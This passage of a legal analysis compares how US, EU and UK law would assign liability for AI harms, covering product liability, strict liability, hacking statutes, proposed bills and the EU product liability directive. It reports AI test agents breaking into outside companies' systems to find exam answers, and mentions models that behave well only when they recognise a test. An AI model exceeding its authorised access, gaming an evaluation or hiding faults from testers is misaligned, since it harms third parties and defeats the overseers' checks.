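If Hugging Face could show that the model was a defective product, it might not have to prove carelessness. Courts developed product liability law for physical goods, but some now apply it to AI. The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought by a mother whose teenage son killed himself after using Character.AI. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

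That distinction would hurt the shop owners who followed MyCity's unlawful advice, because their complaint would be about what a chatbot told them, and help Hugging Face, whose complaint would be about what the agents did. But the ruling does not bind other courts. No appeal court has reviewed it, because Character Technologies agreed in principle in January to settle the Garcia case and others.

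Ramakrishnan warns that product liability might also not cover an internal research model, like the main one in the July breach. The defect might not have been in the model, either. BusinessToday's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology), a nonprofit suing OpenAI, alleges that the company switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that restrict hacking, and then failed to supervise the agents carefully. If so, the fault lay in how OpenAI ran the test, and a model sold with its filters on might not be defective.

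California law already puts part of the burden of proof on the makers of products on the market. In many states, the claimant must show that the maker could have adopted a safer design at a reasonable cost. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant in California can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If a court applied this rule to the model that ranks emergency patients, the developer would need good evidence about the model's controls, including tests of whether nurses noticed its mistakes.

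### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts impose strict liability on a few activities, such as blasting, that they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's argument for adding frontier AI development depends largely on section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that many state courts follow. It tells judges to weigh six factors:

- how high the risk of harm is to people, land or belongings;
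- how great the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk;
- how common the activity is;
- whether the activity suits the place where it happens;
- whether the activity's dangers outweigh its value to the community.

On the first factor, Hugging Face would cite the series of break-ins at several developers. OpenAI might reply that such break-ins are rare, since Anthropic's review found only about one in every 47,000 test runs. On the second, the actual damage was modest, so Hugging Face would have to show what the agents could have done with its production credentials. The fourth factor favours Hugging Face because only a few firms train such models. The fifth means little for an activity on a computer network, although Hugging Face could compare running tests in an internet-connected environment to blasting in a city. The sixth favours OpenAI because cybersecurity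 tests help developers find out whether a model is dangerous before customers get it.

Under the third factor in section 520, Hugging Face's case for strict liability is stronger if it can argue that even reasonable controls could not have made the tests safe. To prove negligence, however, it has to argue that reasonable controls would have prevented the breach. American procedure allows a claimant to plead both, but the evidence for one weakens the other. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeal court refused to impose strict liability for a toxic leak from a railway tank car because ordinary care could have prevented it. A judge who agreed with Jake Williams that the July breach was a failure of control might also refuse to impose strict liability.

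If OpenAI defended itself against a negligence claim by saying that nobody knows how to contain such agents reliably, it would strengthen the case for treating its tests as abnormally dangerous.

### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, fits Hugging Face's losses much better than negligence does. Victims can sue if they lose at least $5,000, including the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring their systems. But the Act requires intentional access without authorisation, and Dickinson Wright points out that this is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agents were breaking into systems. The Act also forbids civil claims for negligently designed software, so showing that OpenAI had poor controls would not be enough.

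Hugging Face would need to find out what people at OpenAI knew, and when. The alert of 27 June would help its case most if they learned from it that the agents were attacking outside systems. If the alert only reported odd behaviour inside the test, it would suggest that OpenAI was careless, but not that it intended to enter anybody's servers.

Lawyers could also argue that the agents' conduct was OpenAI's own. Dickinson Wright notes that under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it. On that view, the break-in was OpenAI's act, but that does not show OpenAI intended it, just as a driver who hits a pedestrian through inattention has not committed assault.

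Law professor Daniel Gervais and Stanford fellow John Nay would allow courts to attribute an agent's apparent intent to the firms behind it, just as courts already attribute employees' intentions to a corporation. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises their five proposed criteria, which are not yet a recognised legal test: how far the system departed from human directions, whether it pursued its goal despite obstacles, whether its makers designed it to earn people's trust, how well anyone can explain its behaviour, and where it was working. The July agents would easily meet the second criterion because they kept going through several companies' defences to find exam answers.

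### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has prevented anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing as a defence in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. For example, a wholesaler whose AI purchasing agent harmed a supplier could not use this defence, even if the wholesaler had little idea how the model worked.

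The law is narrow. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame others for part of the harm. The law does not impose strict liability, so claimants must still prove every element of their case. A developer can still use good records of its tests, monitoring and human oversight to show that it took reasonable care.

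AB 316 does not clearly solve the problem of intent. Suppose OpenAI told a Californian court that none of its staff knew the agents were in Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face could argue that this is the defence AB 316 forbids, put in different words. OpenAI could reply that it was denying knowledge, which California's hacking statute requires the claimant to prove. OpenAI's argument seems stronger, because AB 316 removes a defence without changing what counts as a violation of the hacking statute.

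### The suits against OpenAI

LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, filed in San Francisco on 29 September, raises this issue. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of "knowingly and without permission" accessing Hugging Face's systems, taking or using its data, and introducing a "computer contaminant". LASST cites AB 316 to argue that OpenAI is responsible as both the developer and the deployer of the agents. Its allegation about the disabled classifiers supports a claim that OpenAI knew it was taking a risk, which is not the same as knowing of a break-in.

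LASST also has to explain why it can sue over an attack on somebody else. California's hacking statute lets the owner or lessee of the computers sue, and LASST is neither, so it relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets anyone sue who has lost money or property because of an unlawful business practice. LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the breach, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), provided the spending served the group's existing mission and was separate from the cost of suing. OpenAI could argue that LASST did not divert any resources, because educating people about AI risks is its normal work.

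LASST wants a court order that would stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and make the company change its development practices. The Unfair Competition Law does not provide damages, so Hugging Face would receive no money even if LASST won completely. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer-protection law. According to Dickinson Wright, he wants a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models unless an outside party had approved their safeguards. The company would also have to stop promoting ChatGPT as safe or accurate and close it to Florida's minors. Florida avoids some of Hugging Face's difficulties because it doesn't have to prove that anybody meant to hack a computer. It can show that the advertising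 was deceptive by comparing OpenAI's claims about safety with its incidents. But it would be harder to persuade a court that misleading advertisements justify controlling how a company develops its models.

Dickinson Wright's account of 9 November mentions no ruling in either case.

### The proposals compared

The United States had no federal statute on liability for AI agents by 9 November, but members of Congress had proposed several. The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin (D-Illinois) and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people bring product liability claims over AI systems in federal court. Senator Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) included similar rules in the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft she released on 18 March 2026 (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*).

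On 1 October, Hawley and Chris Murphy (D-Connecticut) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend federal hacking law to AI agents. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the bill would set separate rules for the operators who run agents and the developers who build them.

The Future of Life Institute has written a second model bill for states to go with its product liability bill. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make frontier developers strictly liable for very large harms.

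| Proposal | Who is liable | What triggers liability | What the claimant must prove | Defences that fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a dangerous defect | The failing and that it caused harm; for a design defect, usually a better design too | Contract waivers; for dangerous defects, having taken every care |
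| Blackburn's draft | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or misuse a system | Similar failings, plus breach of a duty of care for chatbots | Much the same as under the AI LEAD Act | Contract waivers |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents | Hacking by an agent | That the operator knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage, or that the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and had reason to know the agent could hack | That nobody intended the break-in |
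| Future of Life Institute's product bill | Frontier developers, distributors and deployers | Harm from a defective frontier model | The defect and that it caused harm | Autonomy; contract waivers; that the model is a service |
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers only | Catastrophic harm | That the model caused the harm, and that the harm reached a threshold | Autonomy; reasonable care; contract waivers |

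### What the federal bills would change

The AI LEAD Act would count financial and reputational injury as harm, which would remove the main obstacle to a negligence claim by Hugging Face. A court could also infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident and other causes did not fully explain it. The claimant would not need to identify a better design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not define.

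But the bill might not help Hugging Face. Its definition of claimants includes companies, yet the section that creates the right to sue mentions only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. Claims about design also depend on the state of the product at the time of sale or distribution, which is awkward to apply to an internal research model. The bill's definition of an AI system, however, is broad enough to cover much ordinary software, including a program that forecasts a wholesaler's chair sales.

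The bill's rules for deployers address the judgment-proof problem. Normally a court must dismiss a deployer from the case if the developer is present and can pay, unless the deployer misused or substantially modified the system. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable for everything the developer would have owed. A hospital that bought a model from a financially weak start-up could therefore have to pay the start-up's share of damages, so it would have a reason to check the firm's finances as well as its safety record.

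Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* adds that the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. This would help past victims, but developers would object that the rules had changed after they made their decisions.

Blackburn's draft would go further by repealing Section 230 two years after the draft becomes law. Section 230, enacted in 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post. Repealing it would affect social media companies at least as much as AI developers.

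The AI Agent Accountability Act fits the July breach best. Existing law requires proof that somebody intentionally entered a computer, whereas the bill would require proof that an operator knowingly ran the agent, which OpenAI did, and that the agent recklessly caused damage. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so courts would have to decide whether to judge the agent's behaviour or that of the people running it. As a developer, OpenAI could hardly deny having reason to know that its agents could hack, since it was testing that ability. The two sides would instead dispute whether its safeguards were reasonable, as in a negligence case. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so prosecutors could apply the new offences only to incidents that happened after the bill became law.

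In the House, Representative Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. It is meant to hold developers accountable for harm their agents cause. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. In July, Hugging Face was a third party with no contract through which it could have demanded better controls.

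### What the model state bills would change

The Future of Life Institute's product bill would settle in advance the question the judge faced in *Garcia* by treating a frontier model as a product, even if customers reached it only through an online service. The bill would also cover harmful outputs, whether or not anybody foresaw them. This might let the shop owners misled by MyCity sue over its advice. But a state law cannot override the constitutional protection of free speech, so developers would probably challenge the part that covers outputs.

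The bill still requires the claimant to prove a defect, but shifts other parts of the burden to the developer. A developer that blames someone else's alteration of the model must prove that the alteration was substantial and that it caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) would not count as substantial. A court could also hold missing records against the developer, so a missing log could help Hugging Face's claim, whereas in an ordinary negligence case it might defeat it.

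Following regulations or industry standards would not by itself protect a developer. Some states are considering the opposite approach. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes proposed safe harbours that would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices. These would reward developers for keeping records and running tests but, like Bryson's audits, could clear a firm even if nobody can stop its system in time.

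Under the ARCH Act, claimants would not have to prove any failing. The act declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so courts would no longer weigh the six factors. Claimants would only have to connect the model to one of four outcomes: at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Deployers, users, cloud providers and universities would be exempt unless they were closely tied to the developer, but they could still be liable under other laws.

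Under these thresholds, the families of 99 people killed in an accident would have to prove negligence or a defect, but if the accident killed 100, none of the families would have to. The bill also counts deaths over 12 months across all of one developer's models, so a family that blamed a chatbot for a suicide could try to show that the developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths in that period. Proving the cause of each death would take far more work than an ordinary lawsuit over one death. The July breach would fall well short of every threshold unless a court decided that Hugging Face was critical infrastructure.

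For open-weight models, the developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes during the five years after release. Victims would have to prove that the developer should have foreseen the danger when it published the weights, but not that it could have controlled the copies, which it could not have done. This less strict form of strict liability would give developers a reason to study, before release, how people might misuse a model.

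### Arguments against the bills

The objection to criminal liability is that it could punish people who meant no harm. Criminal law normally requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that society usually reserves punishment for deliberate wrongdoing because the penalties are severe. A developer that had "reason to know" its agent could hack might have been only careless. Murphy has said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop AI responsibly or "face prison time".

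American law has exceptions. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem and failed to. He was fined $250. The case supports holding executives responsible for controls they have the power to fix, but it gives weaker support for imprisoning them.

Hawley replies that companies should not be able to say their products could be out of control and then avoid responsibility for the damage. This argument is persuasive when a developer warned of the very harm that followed. But it supports civil damages as much as prison, and damages do not require anyone to decide what an executive was thinking.

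Critics also complain that lawsuits would hold back American companies. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, arguing that it could hinder technological development, MeriTalk reports, and opponents of regulation often add that China would benefit. The Fulcrum describes a proposed federal framework under which developers would not be responsible for third parties' misuse of their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability that might lead to excessive lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, could make a developer liable for a dangerous defect revealed by foreseeable misuse.

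The bill's sponsors say that liability and innovation are compatible. In the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can sue if it injures a child, and Durbin tells AI companies to "keep innovating, but do it responsibly". Their bill would also require foreign developers, including Chinese ones, to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. If an American court still could not reach a Chinese developer, the American business using its model could have to pay in its place. American developers would face more lawsuits at home, but they would gain an advantage over foreign rivals whose American customers could be held liable for them.

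### Could federal law override the states?

Developers also object to facing different rules in each state. Congress can override state laws, a power lawyers call pre-emption, and is considering how far to use it. In June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte (R-California) released a discussion draft that would suspend state laws on how developers build AI models. The suspension would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. Saxena reports that states could still regulate how people use AI and apply general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

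Ordinary negligence and product liability law would probably survive such a ban because it applies to every industry. Florida's suit would probably survive for the same reason, at least where it concerns advertising. The Future of Life Institute's bills are more vulnerable because they apply only to frontier AI, and the product bill would have courts examine how a developer tested its model before release. A state could reply that it was compensating victims rather than telling anyone how to build a model, but the bills would put pressure on developers either way. AB 316 looks safer because it covers everyone who uses AI and requires no particular design.

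The liability bills would override less state law. The AI LEAD Act would override state laws only where they conflict with it, and would let states give people stronger protection. Blackburn's draft is intended to create a single national rulebook but would also allow stronger state laws, and Stone warns companies not to assume they can abandon their state compliance programmes.

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In June the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The two positions are consistent only if the draft would be a strong enough law. Charlie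 Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that now contains the safety rules from Obernolte and Trahan's draft.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on that bill in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won control of both chambers in November's elections and are preparing bills on company liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters. If Trump vetoed such a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

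## What must an injured party prove in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

EU legislators have decided that an AI system is a product, while American courts are still deciding the question case by case. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes software a product, whether installed or used over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that first reach the EU market, or enter service there, after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law and may depart from it only where it allows them to.

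Liability under the directive is strict, so injured people have to prove only a defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

### Which harms count

The directive compensates people for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss. If a European city had launched MyCity, shop owners who lost money by following its advice would have had no claim under the directive. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives a similar example, in which the rules exclude a language model's bad career advice but cover injuries caused by a defective self-driving car.

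A chatbot that harms its user's mental health is a harder case because the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. A developer could argue that the chatbot's words were only information. The user would reply that the fault lay in the design, much as the mother in the *Garcia* case did in Florida.

The emergency patient whom a hospital's model ranks too low is in a much better position. Her injury is physical, and it doesn't matter that the hospital bought the model for professional use. Even if a nurse should have caught the mistake, the developer owes the patient full compensation, though national law may let it recover a share from the hospital. That makes it harder for the developer to shift liability onto the nurse.

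Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for the software's defects. As with the Cyber Resilience Act, it is less clear whether the exemption covers a large developer that gives away a model's weights.

### What makes an AI system defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. The developer of the emergency model could not excuse a dangerous ranking by saying that the model had learned to produce it from the hospital's own patients.

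Courts must also consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, the other products that people are likely to connect to the system, and the needs of its intended users. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. Given the experiments with radiologists, a developer would find it hard to argue that a tired nurse's acceptance of a wrong ranking was unforeseeable.

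Developers also get some protection, because releasing a better version of a model does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. They can therefore repair a model without conceding every claim about the old version.

### Disclosure and presumptions

In much of continental Europe, claimants have traditionally had little power to obtain an opponent's documents. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. But the defendant may have to compile new documents for the case and, if the court requires it, present technical evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

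The claimant still carries the burden of proof, but the directive eases it with five rebuttable presumptions.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
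| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

If the law required a product to keep a log, a missing log can trigger the presumption about safety rules. The presumption for excessively difficult cases is probably the most useful for people harmed by AI systems. The preamble mentions machine learning as a reason why proof may be too hard, and claimants need not explain how the system works or why that makes proof difficult. They only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely, although national courts often demand a high degree of probability. The directive doesn't specify how probable "likely" is, so courts in different countries may apply different standards.

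The law firm Jones Day warns in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* that the presumptions could significantly erode the principle that claimants must prove their case. European legislators insisted they were not reversing the burden of proof. Both descriptions are fair, because a claimant must establish something before any presumption applies, but a developer with poor records may then be unable to rebut it.

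Experts disagreed about the disclosure rules at a German parliamentary hearing in April, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). Julian Kulaga of the German chambers of commerce said the government's bill lacked safeguards for trade secrets and could make products more expensive. Felix Methmann of the federation of consumer organisations wanted claimants to have a right to evidence before they sued. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, saw little need for such a right. He expected manufacturers to hand over evidence early when it would persuade a claimant to drop a hopeless case. When the evidence would help the claimant, he thought the claimant should sue at once and force disclosure in court.

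### When a missing update creates liability

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, or that the defect resulted from complying with the law. It can also argue that the defect probably arose after release. This defence is reasonable for a product such as a kettle that someone else has repaired badly.

For software, the directive removes most of that last defence. A manufacturer cannot use it if the defect comes from software, an update, a connected service, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed to maintain safety, provided the cause is within its control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, even if it does not supply them. A developer that hosts its own model can change it at any time, so the developer remains in control until it closes the service.

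Under the directive, a manufacturer that could have issued an update and didn't may have to compensate the person who was hurt, even though the directive does not require anyone to issue updates. The Cyber Resilience Act punishes a failure to fix security flaws with fines, which do not compensate the victim. The directive may also cover more than security flaws, because it refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety". A patient could argue that this includes retraining a medical model that has gone out of date. The manufacturer would point out that the preamble discusses missing updates only in connection with cybersecurity.

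A manufacturer might try to avoid this liability by selling products it cannot update, but a court could decide that a connected device nobody can patch was defective from the start.

Under the other important defence, for development risks, a manufacturer is not liable if the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew. Under the preamble, this includes knowledge that becomes accessible at any time while the manufacturer still controls the product, so a discovery by outside researchers could end the defence for a model that has been in service for three years.

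AI developers may rely heavily on this defence. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its developer could argue that nobody could have found the fault. The claimant could answer that the preamble makes manufacturers responsible for products designed in a way that allows unexpected behaviour. No court has yet had to reconcile these arguments. Member states can keep existing laws that deny the defence, or deny it for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it.

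Developers cannot use contracts to exclude their liability to injured people, and national law cannot cap it. Claimants have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Their rights normally expire ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, even if it results from a model's continuous learning.

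The same concept applies to AI systems that were on the market before the changeover, which stay under the old rules unless somebody substantially modifies them. Where safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and changes or increases the danger. A developer that had planned for regular retraining might therefore argue that its 2025 chatbot was still the same product in 2028.

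### A burn from an unpatched home system

Suppose that in 2028 a woman in Hamburg buys a new home system that uses AI to control her heating and hot water. Two years later, researchers publish a flaw that lets an intruder override the temperature limit. The manufacturer never issues a fix. An intruder uses the flaw, and her shower scalds her.

She begins with hospital records, the researchers' report, a boiler reading that shows water far above the limit, and an app history that shows no security update. She doesn't know how the software works, but this evidence makes her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose its correspondence with the researchers, its test results and the system's logs. The court can also ask for a readable timeline of what the manufacturer knew and did.

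If the manufacturer ignores the order, the court presumes that the system was defective. If it complies, the records might show that an engineer wrote a patch and a manager postponed it. She could then argue that the manufacturer broke the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on fixing flaws without delay. A breach would also lead the court to presume a defect if the rule was meant to prevent this kind of harm. If the records are too technical to settle the matter, she can ask for the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult.

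She must still show that the defect caused her burn. Scalding is a typical result of a heating system losing its temperature limit, so the court would presume that it did. The manufacturer could rebut that presumption by proving that a plumber had fitted a faulty valve and that the water would have been just as hot without the intruder.

The manufacturer's other defences look weak. The rule on missing updates defeats the argument that the system was safe by the standards of 2028 and became dangerous only when attackers learned a new technique. The manufacturer could not call the flaw undiscoverable, because the researchers had published it. The intruder's crime does not reduce the damages. If the manufacturer had issued an update and the woman had carelessly failed to install it, the court could have reduced or refused her compensation.

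If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured party can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If every liable company is bankrupt, she depends on her country having a compensation scheme, which the directive permits but does not require.

### A company with a breached server

The directive gives a right to compensation only to natural persons, meaning human beings. If the July agents had broken into a software company in Lyon instead of Hugging Face, the company could not have claimed under the directive for its own losses. An insurer that has paid an injured person can, however, take over that person's claim.

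Changing that rule alone would not help the company much. The directive excludes professional data and property used exclusively for work. It also treats leaks, such as stolen passwords, separately from the destruction or corruption of data. OpenAI could also argue that it had neither sold the model nor put it into service in the EU, because it was testing an unreleased system. An employee in Lyon who lost family photographs stored on the server would face that last objection too.

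The company would therefore have to rely on national law, which the directive leaves in place. An EU court would normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. French law requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it and has no general bar on claims for financial loss, so a company in Lyon would mainly have to prove carelessness and causation. In Germany, the main provision on negligence protects interests such as health and property, but doesn't cover purely financial loss. A company in Munich would need to show that the agents had damaged its property or interfered with its business in a way the law recognises, or that a law intended to protect it had been broken.

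English law has a similar obstacle. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen cut a factory's power cable. The factory's owner recovered the value of the metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on other batches it couldn't make while the power was off. A company whose servers were corrupted in a breach would want to argue that they are damaged property, like the spoiled metal.

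The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, has published a statement on how English courts would probably treat harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it. Mondaq's *AI Liability* explains that the taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes and negligence to govern most of the rest. A company attacked by a stranger's AI agents has no contract to rely on. But the taskforce thinks developers could be liable if they create a "source of danger", which could plausibly describe hacking agents running in a poorly sealed test environment.

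In all three countries the injured company would usually have to prove fault without the help of the directive's disclosure rules or presumptions. The evidence would be on OpenAI's computers, as it is for Hugging Face in the United States.

### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate law for such cases, the AI Liability Directive. It would have applied to fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. It would have covered any kind of damage that national law already compensated, including financial loss in countries that allow claims for it.

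Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the developer or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it, and could have presumed a breach of duty if they refused. Once a claimant had established that the defendant broke a duty meant to prevent the damage, and that the AI system's output led to the damage, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output if this was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, the court would have presumed this only if it was also excessively difficult to prove.

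In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. Paul Micallef Grimaud, a lawyer in Malta, notes in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) that the Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025. He links the withdrawal to a wider reconsideration of over-regulation in the EU after the United States turned towards deregulation. In his account, the EU first tried to reform liability but ended up relying mainly on duties that developers must meet in advance.

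Technology companies had argued that the new product liability rules and the AI Act already covered the same issues, and that a third law would add uncertainty. Axel Voss, the German politician responsible for the proposal in the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal, arguing that it would leave smaller companies facing different national rules and benefit the largest technology firms.

The companies' argument is fairly strong for the woman in Hamburg, who can claim under the product liability directive without proving fault. It is weak for a breached company, a wholesaler that lost money or a job applicant whom an algorithm rejected unfairly, because the directive covers none of their losses. But the proposal would have given the breached company only limited help. A hacking agent in a laboratory test probably would not have counted as high-risk, so the court could not have ordered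 disclosure under the proposal. The company would also still have had to prove that OpenAI was careless before it could rely on the presumption of causation.

### National laws in early December 2026

By June, only Hungary had adopted its national version of the product liability directive, according to Jones Day. Another ten member states had published drafts: Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania, Croatia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Sweden. Although the directive is supposed to produce uniform rules, Jones Day found notable differences among the national texts.

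The German parliament passed its law in October. The Social Democrats, a party in the governing coalition, say in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that they added a requirement for the authorities that monitor product safety to disclose relevant information too. That could help the woman in Hamburg if other owners had already complained to them. The German rules apply from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

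Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, was further behind. Its government said it would meet the deadline, but it had not published a draft by 4 December, according to the Irish law firm Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

A delay matters to victims because they generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts in a country that missed the deadline would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. If they could not do so, the victim might have to sue the state for its delay instead of the manufacturer for the defect.

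### The Law Commission's proposals

The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the governing statute is still the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act imposes strict liability for defective products but defines a product as goods or electricity, which leaves it doubtful whether software supplied over the internet counts. Northern Ireland has to implement the directive by the same deadline as the member states, according to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*

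Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) reports that the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, warned in a discussion paper of "liability gaps" in which no person or company is responsible for harm an AI system causes. One radical option it raised was to give AI systems legal personality, so that victims could sue the systems themselves. However, a system could not pay damages unless somebody gave it money.

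The Law Commission's consultation, which opened on 8 October 2026, keeps liability with people and companies. Its provisional proposals, listed on the commission's *Product liability* page, would extend the 1987 Act to software, AI systems and the design features of online platforms. Responses are due by 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027. The government would then decide whether to legislate.

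The Law Commission is consulting on whether AI models, as well as AI systems, should count as products, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026). If a small company builds emergency software around a large developer's model, the answer could affect whether an injured patient can sue the large developer or only the small company, which may be unable to pay.

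The proposals would also add seven principles for judging safety, any one of which could establish a defect. Under one, a product would be unsafe if the producer could reasonably have removed or materially reduced a risk without compromising the product's benefits. This would give claimants a clear way to argue that a developer should have added spending limits or a faster stop button. Another principle would apply if comparable products on the market were materially safer. Mondaq's article argues that these principles would be hard to apply without undermining the existing test, which asks what safety people are entitled to expect in all the circumstances.

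The most unusual proposal applies when a claimant has an arguable case but would find it exceptionally difficult to prove a defect. The defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or contest it and bear the burden of proof.

Suppose a patient in Leeds suffers £200,000 of harm after the emergency model ranks her too low. The developer could accept the defect and pay £100,000, or contest the claim and pay the full £200,000 if it lost. If a trial would cost it £40,000 whatever the result, contesting the claim would save money on average only if its chance of losing was below 30%. Good test results and logs would improve a developer's chance of winning, so the scheme gives developers a reason to keep them.

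But it could also let a developer with poor records pay only half of the damages. In the earlier invented example, strict liability for full damages led the developer to spend $12 million a year on controls. If the developer expected to pay only half of the damages, it would pay $10 million without the controls and $14.5 million with them, so it would not buy them. This objection is weaker because courts could adjust the 50%, and because a claimant who cannot prove a defect currently receives nothing under the 1987 Act.

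The patient would still have to prove that the defect caused her harm. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) notes that the commission has not proposed a presumption of causation like the EU's, although it has asked for views on one. This could be a serious gap for emergency patients, because the developer could accept that the ranking was wrong but argue that earlier treatment would have made no difference.

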